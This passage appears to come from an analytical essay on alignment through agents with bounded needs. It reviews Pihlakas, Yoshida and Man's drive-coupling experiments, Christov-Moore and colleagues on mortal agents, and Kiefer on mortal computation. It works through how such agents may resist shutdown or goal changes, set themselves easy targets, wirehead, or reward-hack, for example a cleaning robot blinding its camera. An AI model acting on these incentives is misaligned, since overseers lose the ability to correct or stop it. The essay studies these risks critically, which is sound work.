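Pihlakas hopes that bounded needs will make agents easier to switch off. Whether they do depends heavily on how the designer scores the time after shutdown. Suppose the robot expects a penalty of 2 a day for the next 50 days, or 100 in total. If scoring stops when the robot is off, shutdown brings no penalty, and the robot should try to get itself switched off. If the designer treats an inactive robot as having an empty reserve, with a penalty of 100 a day, shutdown brings a total penalty of 5,000, and the robot has a strong reason to prevent it. The robot would be indifferent only if the penalty for being off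 were also 2 a day.

An agent whose needs concern its own condition is particularly likely to resist shutdown, because designers normally want it to avoid breaking down. To teach a robot not to let its battery die, they have to penalise a dead battery, and the robot may treat being switched off in much the same way. A need about something outside the agent, such as the number of cans in a bin, can also give it a reason to stay on, but only while it expects to help meet that need. Critch's view that living systems persist by continuing to function as decision-makers raises the same concern, since an agent that is shut down can no longer make decisions.

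The proposal handles changes to the agent's goals somewhat better. If a designer wants to raise the target from 10 cans to 12, the robot, judging by its present target, foresees a penalty of 4 a day. This penalty is small, as Pihlakas expects, and the robot may not resist. But raising the target to 30 would bring a penalty of 400 a day. The designer could instead have the robot judge each outcome by the target in force at the time. It would then accept any new target, but it would also gain by setting itself easy ones, which brings back the problem of resettable needs.

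### Agents that share each other's needs

Even a perfectly stable agent that accepted shutdown might let people starve, because keeping itself stable does not help anyone else. Yoshida and Man's hungry agent did not feed its partner until the researchers added half of the partner's drive to its own.

Their simplest experiment lets us calculate why. Each agent's energy is either high or low. High energy drops to low with a probability of 0.1 per step, and low energy stays low until the agent gets food. At every step, the agent that controls the food either eats or passes food to its partner. Drive is minus the logarithm of a preferred probability, which is 0.95 for high energy and 0.05 for low, so drive is 2.94 higher when energy is low than when it is high.

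If the food holder has high energy and its partner is low, passing the food exposes the holder to a 10% chance of becoming low, an expected loss of 0.29. Without any coupling, the holder gets nothing in return, so it always eats. With a weight of 0.5 on the partner's drive, feeding the partner is worth 1.47. Over a single step, any weight above 0.1 would be enough to make the holder share. When both are low, however, a weight of 0.5 makes sharing worth 1.47 while eating is worth 2.94, so the agent feeds itself first. It would put its partner first only if the designer chose a weight above 1.

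Coupling the drives made the agent give food to its partner. An agent that could not see its partner's energy did so very often, whether or not the partner needed food, while one that could see the partner's energy gave food mainly when it was low.

In a larger version, both agents moved around a field and could fetch food. At each step, each agent had a 0.0005 probability of an accident. An injured agent could not move until the other fed it. Agents learned to bring food to an injured partner only when their drives were coupled, even though either agent might later need rescuing.

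Coupling works in these experiments because the designer writes another agent's welfare into the objective. This seems reasonable, but the result comes from the added term rather than from stability, since an ordinary reward could include the same term. The term would also be much harder to write for people, whose welfare is not a single energy level. And if an agent has to judge its partner's need from outward signs, it might learn to change the signs instead of meeting the need, which would be an indirect form of wireheading. The experiments didn't test this because the food holder had no action that could change the signs.

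### Could mortal agents come to care?

In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) argue that agents could develop concern for others without a designer writing it in. They want agents to be vulnerable, so that the world can damage their sensors, limbs or decision-making, and mortal, so that some failures are permanent. Such an agent has to work to stay alive, and over a long and uncertain future its best strategy is to keep many options open, or in their terms to maximise *empowerment*, the influence its actions have on what happens later. Other agents can widen or narrow those options, so the agent has a reason to keep useful partners alive and capable, and may come to treat reliable ones as extensions of itself.

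The argument explains why an agent might help those it depends on. But this help lasts only as long as the dependence, and people worried about AI safety mostly worry about systems that no longer need us. Lasting care would come from the further step of counting a partner as part of oneself rather than just finding it useful, and that step is the most speculative part of the argument.

Christov-Moore and colleagues outline a framework but run no experiments. They call the work of Yoshida and Man the most directly relevant evidence, but it fits their framework poorly. The agents in the field were vulnerable and sometimes needed each other, yet they helped only when the researchers had coupled their drives. A defender can reply that the test was weak because accidents happened only about once in 2,000 steps per agent, so an agent that mainly weighs the next 100 steps has only about a 5% chance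 of needing rescue in that time. An experiment with frequent accidents and no coupling would be much more informative.

They also cite a simulation of an agent and a pet, based on the maximum occupancy principle, under which agents seek varied behaviour. The agent gave up some of its own freedom to let the pet move more, although its objective did not mention the pet's welfare. But the pet's state was among the states whose variety the agent valued, so the designer had already connected the agent's objective to the pet, though less directly than by adding a drive. More movement is also not always better for a pet or a person.

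They also argue that an agent used to permanent losses would become cautious about drastic actions in general. This is plausible for losses that reduce the agent's own options, but it is less clear why an agent should avoid irreversible harm to others that doesn't affect its own future.

Christov-Moore and colleagues concede that an agent motivated to persist might resist shutdown or correction. They answer that a powerful agent with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, and that a vulnerable one may be more open to correction because it shares some priorities with us. They offer no evidence for either claim. Shared priorities can also cause conflict, for instance when two agents need the same electricity.

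### Whether real stakes need special hardware

Kiefer (2025) argues in *On the possibility of deep alignment* that simulated needs are not enough, because real desire requires *mortal computation*, in which the program cannot be separated from its hardware and is lost when the hardware fails. The physical processes that keep a living body going also drive its behaviour. A digital computer suppresses random fluctuations in its parts so that it can follow a program exactly, and anyone can copy that program to another machine. On this view, attaching a penalty to a simulated battery level does not give a system real desire.

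He says this explains reward hacking. A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess may switch off its camera, because it has no motivation of its own to keep the room clean. He also sees a reassuring trade-off between motivation and ease of scaling. Digital systems can share knowledge easily and grow without limit, but he thinks they lack sophisticated motivation, while systems with real motivation would be harder to copy and scale up.

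The explanation of reward hacking is doubtful, because living things do it too. The rats that pressed a button to stimulate their brains, and those that took more and more cocaine, had mortal bodies and real needs. The reassurance also holds only if harm requires genuine desire. A robot that switches off its camera leaves the room dirty whether or not it wants anything, and a more capable system could do far more damage in the same way.
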